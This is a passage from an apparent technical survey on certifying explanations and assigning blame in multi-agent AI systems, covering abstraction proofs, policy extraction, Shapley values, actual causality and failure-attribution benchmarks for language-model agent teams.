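Part of that difference arises because the older method explains only the first failure in a plan and can miss that a task needs two robots. In one example, the answer depended on the second failure, so nobody could have worked it out from the older explanation. Participants rated the new explanations as more satisfying and easier to act on, but not significantly more complete, probably because they couldn't tell how many failures a plan contained. They saw only plans and explanations, so their scores show that people can apply the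 explanations, not that the explanations are true of the robots.

### When "feasible" is wrong

Boggess and colleagues give a flawed proof in their appendix that if the program finds a path, the trained team can carry out the plan. They argue that every transition in the abstraction comes from at least one sampled step of the real team, so a path made of such transitions must correspond to a real run. However, two neighbouring transitions on the path may come from different runs, which were in the same abstract state but in different real situations.

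A small example satisfies all their assumptions and gives a wrong answer. Three rooms lie along a circular corridor, and a robot starts between room 1 and room 3. It chooses a direction at random and clears the rooms in order. By the end, its battery has just enough charge to pick up a soil sample that lies beside room 1, but only if the robot is already there. There are two possible runs:

- room 1, room 2, room 3, then the robot stops;
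- room 3, room 2, room 1, then the robot collects the sample.

An operator asks whether the robot can clear room 1, then room 2, and later collect the sample. The robot never does this, because clearing room 1 before room 2 leaves it too far from the sample. In another run, it clears room 2 first and then collects the sample. Both runs pass through the abstract state "all three rooms cleared", which doesn't record where the robot is. The model checker can follow the first run into that state and the second run out of it, so the program wrongly reports that the plan is feasible.

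The answer "feasible" is reliable if a single recorded run contains the whole plan, so the program could look for such a run among its recordings before giving that answer. The answer is also reliable if pieces from different runs meet in exactly the same real situation, because the policy chooses its next action from the current situation alone. If the agents have memories, those have to match too. Such pieces will rarely meet if positions and speeds are continuous, since the robots almost never return to exactly the same situation.

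### When "infeasible" is wrong

The proposition states that if the program finds no path, the explanations will be correct and cover every failure in the plan. The proof shows that the program explains and repairs each failure and eventually stops, then treats the explanations as correct by definition. But these are failures in the abstraction, and the team may be able to do things that did not occur in any sampled run. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge this in their main text, where they claim only that a plan is infeasible "with high probability" after enough sampling, but the proposition omits that condition.

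Suppose the robots clear the obstacle before putting out the fire in 5% of missions. The chance that none of ten independent runs includes this is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The operator would then read that the robots must put out the fire first, although they sometimes don't. It would take 59 independent runs to bring the risk of missing this behaviour below 5%.

The program chooses where the ten extra runs start, so they are not independent missions. This can make a rare behavior much more likely to appear. Suppose robot II puts out the fire alone in a tenth of missions, and in half of those it goes on to clear the obstacle alone too. If the first sample includes robot II putting out the fire alone, a new run that starts right afterwards has a one-in-two chance of showing it clear the obstacle alone. A run from the start of a mission has a one-in-twenty chance of showing both. The program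 starts its next run from a different abstract state, so it doesn't get ten attempts from the best starting point.

The advantage disappears when the rare choice comes at the start of a mission. A run that starts after the fire is out can't include the robots clearing the obstacle first. Useful runs have to start near the beginning of a mission, and if ten runs start at the very beginning, all ten still miss the behaviour about 60% of the time.

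The runs that built the abstraction lower the overall risk, but they could always have missed some rarer behaviour. For example, 200 independent missions have about a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of missions. If a behaviour never occurs in a set of independent missions, they still support an upper limit on its probability, as an error-free sample does for an explainer's error rate. The extra runs don't count towards this limit because they don't start where missions start.

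More sampling would not correct every explanation. Suppose the robots always put out the fire first, but only because it is closest to their starting point. The program would produce the same formula and the same sentence about what they must do first. The robots do follow that order under this policy, but the stated reason is false, since the fire doesn't prevent them from clearing the obstacle. To find out whether the order is required, somebody would have to make the robots try the other one.

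When no sampled run completed a task, the program reports only that, and the statement is true as written. The other explanations could also be limited to the sampled runs, for example "in every sampled run, the fire was out before the robots cleared the obstacle". Such statements can be proved, but they are less useful to an operator who wants to know about the next mission.

In the 2025 successor, for teams under partial observation, Boggess and colleagues interpret the recordings more cautiously. Their method answers questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" from the diagrams of 100 recorded runs, and it uses "may" for any condition whose place in the order is unknown. For nine search-and-rescue agents with seven tasks, the answer contained nine definite conditions and two uncertain ones. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, all 153 conditions were uncertain. In a study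 with 20 people, summaries based on the diagrams raised the average score from 3.1 to 4.25 out of 6.

The theorem in that paper applies to each diagram, but not to the answers that the program derives from many diagrams. The word "may" expresses only uncertainty about the order of tasks within the recorded runs, and doesn't account for behaviour missing from them. In the nine-agent search-and-rescue setting, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the next run would very likely produce a new one.

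### Abstractions that allow too much

Proving that a team never does something requires an abstraction that includes everything the team could do. The abstraction may also include impossible behaviour, because a property that holds for every path in it still holds for every real run. Proving that a team can do something requires an abstraction that includes only paths the team can actually follow, though it may omit some of them. An abstraction made by merging sampled runs may include impossible paths and omit possible ones, so it supports neither kind of proof.

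An abstraction that allows more behavior than the real system can be very simple. In Heng's experiment, three language-model agents kept exceeding a shared limit of 20 commands until the surrounding software refused the 21st. A model of this system needs only a counter from 0 to 20 and the assumption that the agents may try anything at any time. No path through the model executes a 21st command, so the limit provably holds whatever the agents write to one another. This proof supports the explanation that the team stopped at 20 because the software refused the next command.

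The same model is useless for most other questions about the team, such as why the agents used their commands as they did, because it permits every way of using them. Sampling can't easily answer them either, because a language-model agent's next action can depend on the whole conversation so far. An abstraction that records only completed tasks would put very different conversations into one state, which would make paths that join pieces of different runs especially likely.

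### Rules that replace the network

If the agents follow explicit rules, a program can examine the rules directly instead of sampling what the agents do. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate networks and then proved properties of the trees. In each round, their method, VIPER, runs the current tree in the game, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and trains the next tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to states in which a bad choice would lose the most reward.

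One of Bastani and colleagues' games is a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The ball's movement and the tree's decisions follow linear formulas within each of a finite number of regions, so the whole game can be written as a list of inequalities. A solver searched for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and doesn't return there within 40 steps, and it found one that the paddle missed. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, the solver showed that there were none, which proves that the tree never loses from any of the infinitely many starting positions in the upper half.

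The proof applies to the decision tree, not to the network it imitates. If the tree replaces the network in play, the tests on the path through the tree accurately describe both which move is made and how it is chosen. When the network still chooses the moves, those tests give the right move only where the tree and the network agree, and even there they may give the wrong reason for it.

A faithful explanation can still be hard to use. VIPER's trees had up to about a thousand nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves, even though a program can always list the rules that led to an action.

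Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward an imitator loses. If a game has T steps and ε is the average training loss, the imitator's total reward falls short of the network's by at most T·ε plus a small extra term. But the proof requires a convex loss function, for which training can reliably approach the best solution. They acknowledge that the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the bound doesn't apply to the trees they extracted.

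*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams, with one tree per agent and at most six levels of tests per tree. It compared two ways of training the trees. In the simpler one, each tree learns while networks still control all the other agents. In the other, also called MAVIPER, the trees grow together, and the program predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do.

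The difference shows in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which one matters. Defenders whose trees were trained separately mostly both watched the real target, while those whose trees were trained jointly mostly watched different ones. Against a range of opponents, the jointly trained defenders succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for the separately trained ones, so imitating each agent well was not enough to imitate the team well. When a full-depth MAVIPER tree replaced just one agent's network, it kept at least 75% of the network's performance in every game tested, but there is no proven bound that would cover other games.

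### A bound on lost performance

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, translates a network into an ordered list of rules in the programming language Prolog and proves a bound that does cover the finished program. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before, and let R be the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. Let ε be the share of situations in which the program and the network choose different actions, weighted by how often the network's own runs visit them. Then

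J(network) − J(program) ≤ 2·R·ε / (1 − γ)².

"Network" here means a version that always takes its most probable action. The proof starts from a known identity:

J(network) − J(program) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s)·A(s).

The sum runs over all situations s, and d(s) is the share of time that the network's runs spend in s, with later steps again counting for less. A(s) is the gain from taking the network's action once in s and following the program afterwards, compared with following the program throughout. A(s) is zero where the network and the program choose the same action. Elsewhere it is at most 2R/(1 − γ), because every total reward lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). The values of d(s) add up to ε over the situations where they disagree, which gives the bound.

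Garrido-Merchán describes this as the counterpart of VIPER's guarantee for trees, although the VIPER proof doesn't cover trees. The new bound needs no assumption about training and holds for any program with deterministic rules, regardless of how the rules were found.

The bound is also extremely loose. Garrido-Merchán tested it on a game in which a robot fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, with γ = 0.99 and R = 0.99. The bound is then 19,800·ε, while the best possible total reward is 0.81. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require the program and the network to disagree in at most about five weighted situations in a million. For well-trained networks, the bound came to about 990, while the actual difference was 0.07, in the program's favour.

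The bound is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement costs as much as any disagreement could. Garrido-Merchán therefore keeps the actual size of A(s) in each situation:

| J(network) − J(program) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s)·|A(s)|.

For the well-trained networks, the second bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the first and equalled the true difference, because the program's choice was at least as good as the network's wherever the two disagreed. Computing the second bound requires a complete model of the game, which had 16,944 reachable situations. With that model, one can also calculate both total rewards exactly and subtract them, so the bound is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter.

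A program can earn a high reward without being a good explanation of the network. In a later stage, an optimiser edits the program's rules and keeps every edit that raises the reward. When the original networks were undertrained, the edited programs outperformed them and reached the best possible reward in 14 of 15 cases. But the edited programs matched the original network's behaviour in only about 71% of the situations the network visited.

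### From one agent to five

Garrido-Merchán states the bound for a single agent, but the proof doesn't depend on the number of agents. The bound also holds for a team that shares one reward if the state covers all agents and their combined actions count as a single action. ε is then the rate at which the program's combined action differs from the network's. Under partial observation, the state must also include whatever each agent remembers. The bound doesn't extend to opponents who adapt when the program replaces the network, because the program and the network would then face different opponent behavior.

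Joint disagreement is easy to limit if each agent has its own rules. The combined action differs whenever at least one agent's action differs, so for five agents

ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅.

In a team of five agents, if each agent's rules disagree with its network in 2% of situations, the rules and the networks produce different joint actions in at most 10% of situations. The figure is exactly 10% if no two disagreements occur in the same situation, 9.6% if the disagreements are independent, and 2% if they always coincide.

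All five rates have to be measured over the same distribution of situations, the one that the original team visits. Rates from five separate tests, in which one agent follows its rules and the other four keep their networks, may not meet this condition. The replaced agent can lead the team into situations that the original team seldom reaches, and these situations would differ from test to test.

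Joint disagreement of 10% also makes the bound on reward uninformative. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound allows a loss of 2,000, although no two policies can differ by more than 200. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require a joint rate of no more than 0.05%, or 0.01% per agent. The tighter bound doesn't help much here because it requires covering every joint situation. If each of five robots could be in 16,944 situations, the team could be in about 1.4 × 10²¹.

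Continuous observations can't be listed, so Garrido-Merchán divides each measured quantity, such as a speed or an angle, into B ranges. Under some smoothness conditions, the best possible rule list then disagrees with the network at a rate of at most a constant divided by B. This guarantees that a good list exists, but not that the program finds it. In the pole-balancing experiments, the rule lists earned less reward than VIPER's trees.

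The number of cases that the rules must distinguish can also grow roughly as B^(d−1) for d measured quantities when the boundary between two actions is slanted. Halving the disagreement means doubling B, which multiplies the cases by 128 when there are eight quantities. For a single rule list covering five agents with four quantities each, it would multiply the cases by about 524,000. With five separate lists, it would multiply the cases in each list by only eight, as long as every agent acts on its own four quantities alone. Partial observation makes a team's behaviour harder to explain from its records, but in this respect it would make the team easier to translate into rules.

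### Tested claims and measured scores

Other recent work leaves the network in control of the agents and tests explanations against it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts an explanation of a trained policy and then checks its own draft. The method, FAX, splits the draft into separate claims. If a claim rests on unreliable evidence, the language model plans up to three tests, such as changing the situation and running the policy again. Suppose one claim is that an agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. If the agent still makes the pickaxe when all the iron is gone, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

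Each test shows what the policy does in one altered situation. A claim that passes is a generalisation from at most three tests, and Kim and colleagues don't prove that it holds in other situations. Instead, they measure how well the final explanations predict the policy's behaviour. A second language model reads an explanation, proposes five changes to the situation and predicts the policy's action after each one. The researchers then compare these predictions with what the policy does. In 41 scenarios from a survival game, 46% of the predictions based on FAX explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 18% when the first language model reflected on its draft without running tests.

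The 46% is not the share of true statements in an explanation, because the questions depend on what each explanation claims, and the second model can misread the explanation. The scenarios also involve single agents, and the choice of test would matter more for a team. In the alarm state (1,1,1), for example, switching off agent 3 would refute the claim "agent 3 raised the alarm", while switching off agents 1 and 2 would support it.

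In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) build the explanation into the team's networks. Each agent condenses what it has seen into a small set of learned concepts and values its possible actions by a weighted sum of these concepts. Because the weights are part of the computation, there is more reason to consider them mechanistically faithful than an explanation produced afterwards. But the concepts have no human labels, and training only encourages them to retain enough information to reconstruct what the agents observed. Nothing guarantees that a name someone later gives a concept is right. The weights also depend on the concepts of all the agents, so one agent's record isn't enough to explain its choice. Sun and colleagues support the method with experiments on foraging and the strategy game StarCraft, which don't guarantee faithfulness. They report that the teams perform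 competitively and that the learned concepts are coherent enough to help people analyse how the agents coordinate.

In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) look for the moments in a game when an agent's choice matters. Each agent has a second network, called a mask, that determines at every step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. The goal is to randomise as much as possible without changing the total reward. The steps where the agent must still follow its policy are the critical ones, and the agents share these findings with each other.

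That goal is hard to optimise directly, so training minimises the squared difference between the mask's average output and a threshold of 0.5. A mask that outputs 0.5 at every step reduces this difference to zero but identifies no critical steps. The full algorithm adds a term for preserving the reward, but Maliha and Hougen don't prove that the steps it finds are critical.

The measurements reported for MAGIC-MASK are also hard to interpret. Randomising the agents' actions at the steps it had picked out lowered the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% in four games, compared with 10.1% to 14.9% for other methods. A larger drop suggests that the steps mattered more, yet the paper also presents these figures as a sign of robustness, for which a smaller drop would be better. A score called "fidelity between agents", at 0.91 to 0.92, measures how similarly the agents behave under shared masks, but not how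 well an explanation matches the policy it explains.

Masks that vary one agent at a time would also miss agents that can substitute for one another. In the alarm state (1,1,1), for example, each of three separate masks would mark its agent's signal as irrelevant.

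## Can blame and credit among agents be certified?

Masks that vary one agent at a time apply the *but-for test*, which courts also use. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In (1,1,1), no single agent's signal is a but-for cause of the alarm. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies the test to sets of actions. The sets that pass are the smallest reversing sets, so the alarm has two causes: the signals of agents 1 and 3 together, and the signals of agents 2 and 3 together.

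*Actual causation*, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define it, extends the test by letting the tester hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If the three signals are the only variables, this makes no difference, because the other agents' signals keep their values anyway. It matters when the model also describes how the software runs. For the version that never reads a3 if a1 and a2 are both 1, the model can include a variable for "the program read a signal from agent 3", which was false that night. If the tester holds this variable at false and removes agent 1's signal, the alarm stays silent. Agent 1's signal is now a cause on its own, and so is agent 2's, while agent 3's signal is not part of any cause.

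Shapley values can also divide an outcome among agents. Let v(S) be what the agents in S achieve without the others. Agent i's value is the average amount it adds, over all the orders in which n agents could join:

φ_i = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i. For the alarm, v(S) is 1 if signals from S alone would sound it. Agent 3 tips the result in four of the six orders, all except the two in which agents 1 and 2 both come before it. Agents 1 and 2 each tip it in one. The values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

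The table also gives the *degree of responsibility*, which Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced. An agent scores m/k for a cause, where m is the number of actions in the cause that belong to the agent, and k is the total number of actions in the cause plus any others the tester had to hold fixed. The agent's degree of responsibility is its highest such score. The signals are the only variables here.

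| State | Agents that pass the but-for test alone | Responsibility of agents 1, 2, 3 | Shapley values of agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | none | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

An engineer can check the but-for column by disconnecting one agent. A responsibility of 1/2 means that one other action would have to change too, and the agents' degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. A Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any single experiment. For example, agent 3 gets two thirds of the credit in (1,1,1), but removing it doesn't change the outcome.

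### What the Shapley axioms prove

Shapley values come with a uniqueness theorem. They are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Dummy: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: agents that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, so are the shares.

The axioms determine a single division once the function v is given, but somebody has to define v by deciding what an absent agent does. Different choices can give different divisions, each of which satisfies every axiom. The values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 assume that an absent agent stays silent. If it instead signals at random half the time, the three signals raise the chance of an alarm from 5/8 to 1. The Shapley values of this increase are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, so agent 3's share falls from 67% to 56%. If a disconnected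 detector signals by default, as some safety equipment does, the alarm sounds whoever is absent and all three values are zero.

The values also don't depend on how the software works, because v reflects only the rule. Agent 3 gets 2/3 even if the program never read its signal. The theorem certifies a fair division under a chosen v, but it doesn't establish what caused the alarm.

### Sampling error in large teams

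Exact Shapley values require v for up to 2^n groups. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) estimates them for teams trained by reinforcement learning. The method picks a random group, plays one episode with agent i and one without, and records the difference in the team's reward. It averages M such differences per agent. This average estimates the Shapley value only if the group consists of the agents that come before i in a random order. If every group were equally likely, the averages for the alarm would approach 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 5/4 instead of 1.

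With M = 1,000 and three equally fast predators chasing a prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the estimates were off by 8% for the two faster ones and 53% for the slowest, whose value was so close to zero that a small error was a large percentage of it. In an apple-harvesting game, one of six agents had a value near zero, and removing it left the team's reward unchanged at about 450.

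Heuillet and colleagues measured these errors on small teams, but a guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality if the team's reward always lies between 0 and some maximum R. Each difference then lies between −R and R. All n estimates are within ε·R of the true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

M ≥ 2 · ln(2n/δ) / ε².

For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, five agents need about 4,200 differences each and 100 agents about 6,600. That slow growth is misleading, because 100 agents each receive only 1% of the reward on average, and an error of 5% would be larger than that share. Estimating their values to within 0.1% of R requires 16.6 million differences per agent under the bound. In the apple game, 1,000 differences for each of five agents took about ten hours. The bound assumes the worst case, and differences that vary little would need fewer samples.

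More samples don't help with the choice of v, which a person has to make. Heuillet and colleagues replaced absent agents with an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, or one that copies a teammate's actions. In the apple game, doing nothing and copying a teammate gave values that differed by 73 reward units on average, almost as much as an average agent's share of the total. They prefer the agent that does nothing, a sensible baseline, because randomly moving agents destroy apple trees.

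### When agents react to one another

Shapley values of average reward can't explain why a particular mission failed. For single runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt actual causation to teams under partial observation. Each agent has an *information state*, which is the part of the history it bases its next action on.

In one of their examples, an assassin visits a victim's table twice and poisons the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it on the first visit, leaves it alone on the second, and the victim dies. Preventing the first poisoning wouldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water on the second visit. By the but-for definition, the cause is therefore the first poisoning together with the later decision not to poison the water. Actual causation holds that later decision fixed, so the first poisoning alone is the cause.

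Holding actions fixed creates a different problem when one agent responds to another. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who saw this poisons the wine. If the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there, the victim would have lived, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

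Triantafyllou and colleagues define a cause by starting from a minimal set of changes that would have prevented the outcome, including the changes needed in the agents' reactions. An action belongs to the cause only if its agent would have been in the same information state in the altered history. The other changes are classed as conditions. Under this definition, the only cause is the first poisoning in the first example and the assassin's choice of the wine in the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, provided the causal model is known, their definition always respects information states and never uses more changes than necessary.

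The measure of responsibility also changes. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assassin who would have tried again is only 1/2 responsible, while one who planned a single attempt is fully responsible. The new measure makes both fully responsible because it doesn't count an agent's own conditions.

An analysis of the card game Goofspiel, with 12 actions per game, shows how much the definitions differ in practice. In most games, at least two actions that counted as parts of causes under actual causation failed the information-state requirement. Correcting for these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The older definition is wrong in these cases only if one accepts the requirement.

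Finding every cause also takes a large search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes. It computes responsibility scores from the causes found, so the scores leave out any cause the search misses.

### Why data can leave a counterfactual open

Suppose an AI recommends treatment C, the patient dies, and, according to the records, treatments C and E each save half of all patients. We can't tell from these records whether E would have saved this patient. If half of all patients survive with either treatment and the rest survive with neither, E would have made no difference. But if half respond only to C and the other half only to E, E would certainly have worked. Both possibilities produce the same records, and even a randomized trial couldn't distinguish them,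 because nobody can give both treatments to the same patient from the same starting point.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, resolve this with an assumption called *noise monotonicity*. Each random event depends on a hidden number u, its possible outcomes have a fixed order, and a higher u never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whatever the circumstances. If survival ranks above death, a patient with a high u survives either treatment, so E would have made no difference. They prove that this assumption, with independent hidden numbers and a known order for every variable, determines the counterfactuals they need. They also prove that such a model can reproduce the statistics of any team in their framework, so data can't refute the assumption.

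The order matters when there are more than two outcomes. In a test where six agents moved up, down or straight ahead through a network, assuming a wrong order could make the estimates considerably worse. However, the error was low for the exact reverse of the right order, because the paper's identification formula gives the same counterfactuals for an order and its reverse.

A simulator can rerun an event with the same random numbers, but the answer then depends on how the programmer used those numbers.

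### Dividing an effect that passes through other agents

Even when the counterfactual is known, the effect can be hard to divide among the agents. Suppose agent 3 now repeats agent 1's signal, and all three agents signal. Without agent 1's signal, agent 3 would also have been silent and the alarm would not have sounded, but this doesn't settle how much of the effect passed through agent 3.

An *agent-specific effect* measures this by comparing the actual history with a hypothetical one in which agent 1 keeps its original action, the selected agents act as they would have if agent 1 had acted differently, and everyone else acts as they actually did. In the alarm example, agent 1 still signals but agent 3 doesn't. The signals from agents 1 and 2 still set off the alarm, so the effect through agent 3 is zero. The direct effect is also zero, because the alarm would still have sounded if agent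 1 had been silent and agent 3 had kept signalling. Yet the total effect is the whole alarm, because if agent 1 had been silent, agent 3 would have been silent too and the alarm wouldn't have sounded.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula whose parts do add up. Write Y(action, reactions) for the expected outcome, with 0 for what actually happened and 1 for the alternative. Then

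Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [ Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) ] + [ Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) ].

The first bracket is the effect through the agents' later actions, and the second is the effect through the environment. For the alarm, they are 0 and −1, so the entire effect is attributed to the environment. If we used Y(1,0) as the intermediate step instead, which is equally valid, the entire effect would be attributed to the agents. Both splits are exact, because the theorem guarantees that the parts add up but not that there is only one correct way to divide the effect.

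The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part among them. In a simulated treatment for sepsis, a clinician followed an AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. With vasopressors instead, it would have had a 0.82 probability of success. Of this, 0.374 came through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. If the clinician couldn't be expected to foresee the AI's reactions, Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame. They estimated each effect from 100 sampled histories, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in each estimate at about 0.14 with 95% confidence.

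Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values always summed to the joint effect, as the theorem requires. In another experiment, two robots followed instructions from a language model, which changed its instruction after one robot picked up a different object. The language model's Shapley value was zero. The method always assigns zero to an agent that affects the outcome only by instructing others, because it already credits the others with their changed actions.

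### Testing explanations of driving

With a simulator, a language model can run but-for tests itself. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for automated driving. Over several rounds, the language model simulates what would happen if a vehicle acted differently or were absent, and then writes an explanation.

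In one scene, Vehicle 0 changed lanes as Vehicle 1 merged. In the simulations, Vehicle 0 continued smoothly in its lane if Vehicle 1 didn't merge, but had to slow down significantly if it stayed in its lane despite the merge. These tests support the claim that the merge caused the lane change. Gyevnár and colleagues also show an explanation from the model DeepSeek-R1 that Vehicle 0 changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid Vehicle 1. The two tests don't establish this, because passing a but-for test doesn't rule out other necessary causes.

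An external language model rated the explanations. AXIS raised their perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for every model tested, and raised the accuracy of predictions about vehicles' goals by 23% for four of the models. Predictions of actions were about as accurate as with other methods. These results measure how useful the explanations are but don't prove that they are true.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that uses only observed driving. It defines a vehicle's intention as the probability that it will reach a desired situation and perform a desired action there. Montese notes that a high value can mean either that the vehicle favours the goal or that the traffic makes it easy to reach. Work on separating the two is still in progress.

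### Finding the step where a language-model team failed

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well methods can identify the agent responsible for a failure from the long written records that teams of language models leave. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and look for the earliest decisive mistake. The best method in their tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%.

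The best 2026 results are much higher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMFA, which traces how an error spreads from step to step and looks for agents stuck in loops. The table compares it with CHIEF, an earlier method that ranks possible errors with a causal graph. The 58 hand-crafted logs come from one carefully designed team and are up to 130 steps long. The 126 generated logs come from automatically assembled teams and have at most ten steps.

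| Method | Right agent, hand-crafted | Right step, hand-crafted | Right agent, generated | Right step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One prompt with the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA's lead on hand-crafted steps is two logs. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current frontier models might do better. *StepFinder* (2026), which uses language models only to encode the text, also outperforms methods based on language models on this benchmark, but EMFA's comparison doesn't include it.

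*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times. In tests reported in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many predictions of the failure step for the hand-crafted logs missed by more than 30 steps.

The correct answers in Who&When are themselves judgments. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them with each other. They didn't test the labels by rerunning the teams with the mistakes corrected. EMFA's final "counterfactual verification" is also a judgment, in which a language model predicts what a correction would have done.

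The definition of a decisive error also varies. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are corrected too, whereas Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run continue from the correction. Suppose one agent misreads a table, another later confuses two units, and either mistake alone would make the answer wrong. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the misreading is decisive because the later confusion is corrected along with it. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, if the confusion over units would still occur, the failure has no decisive error, because correcting either mistake alone leaves the answer wrong. For the same reason, no single agent passes the but-for test in (1,1,1).

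Replaying the run provides better evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent regenerate a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, using Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome in a replay, and cautions that a correction can work without targeting the earliest cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) proposes requiring such an experiment, or an estimator validated against such experiments, for each claim about why an agent failed.

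Commercial models may not allow replays with the same random choices. Without such replays, repeated runs can show how often a correction helps, but not whether it would have made the original run succeed. Estimating one success rate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence can take 185 runs, so testing each step of a 50-step log separately could take 9,250 runs.

### A guarantee for the location of an error

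*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that offers more than measured accuracy. It returns a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The agents can then go back to the point before that stretch and try again.

The method needs n failed runs with labelled errors that nobody used to train the underlying scorer. For each run, it calculates how high a threshold must be for the stretch to include the labelled step. It sorts these n thresholds and uses the one in position

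k = ⌈ (n + 1) · (1 − α) ⌉

for new failures, where α is the permitted error rate. If the new run is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its own threshold is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks among the k lowest is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 labelled runs and α = 0.1, k is 90, and the stretch contains the labelled step with a probability of 90% (ties between thresholds can only raise it).

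The guarantee holds no matter how bad the scorer is, but a bad scorer produces long stretches, and a stretch that covers the entire log doesn't help locate the error. The 90% is also an average over runs, so if four fifths of failures are short and the method always succeeds on them, it can miss half of the long ones and still meet the guarantee.

The steps within a run depend on one another, so separate guarantees for each step don't combine into one for the run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Treating each run as a single case avoids this problem. But the runs still have to be exchangeable, and a change to the agents or their tasks can break that assumption. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows the effect on a related guarantee, which concerns answers rather than errors. When all the other agents agreed on a wrong answer, the share of predicted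 sets containing the right one fell from 90% to 74%.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with the labels. If experts chose the wrong step in the labelled runs, the method will reliably locate the kind of step that experts choose. If the labels came from replays instead, the guarantee would apply to steps whose correction has been shown to change the outcome, but each label would require many more runs.

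## Can one verify that each agent will learn why an outcome occurred?

Replays and labelled logs help people explain a failure after it happens. Before deploying a system, designers can also ask whether it will always give its agents enough information to work out the cause of an outcome themselves.

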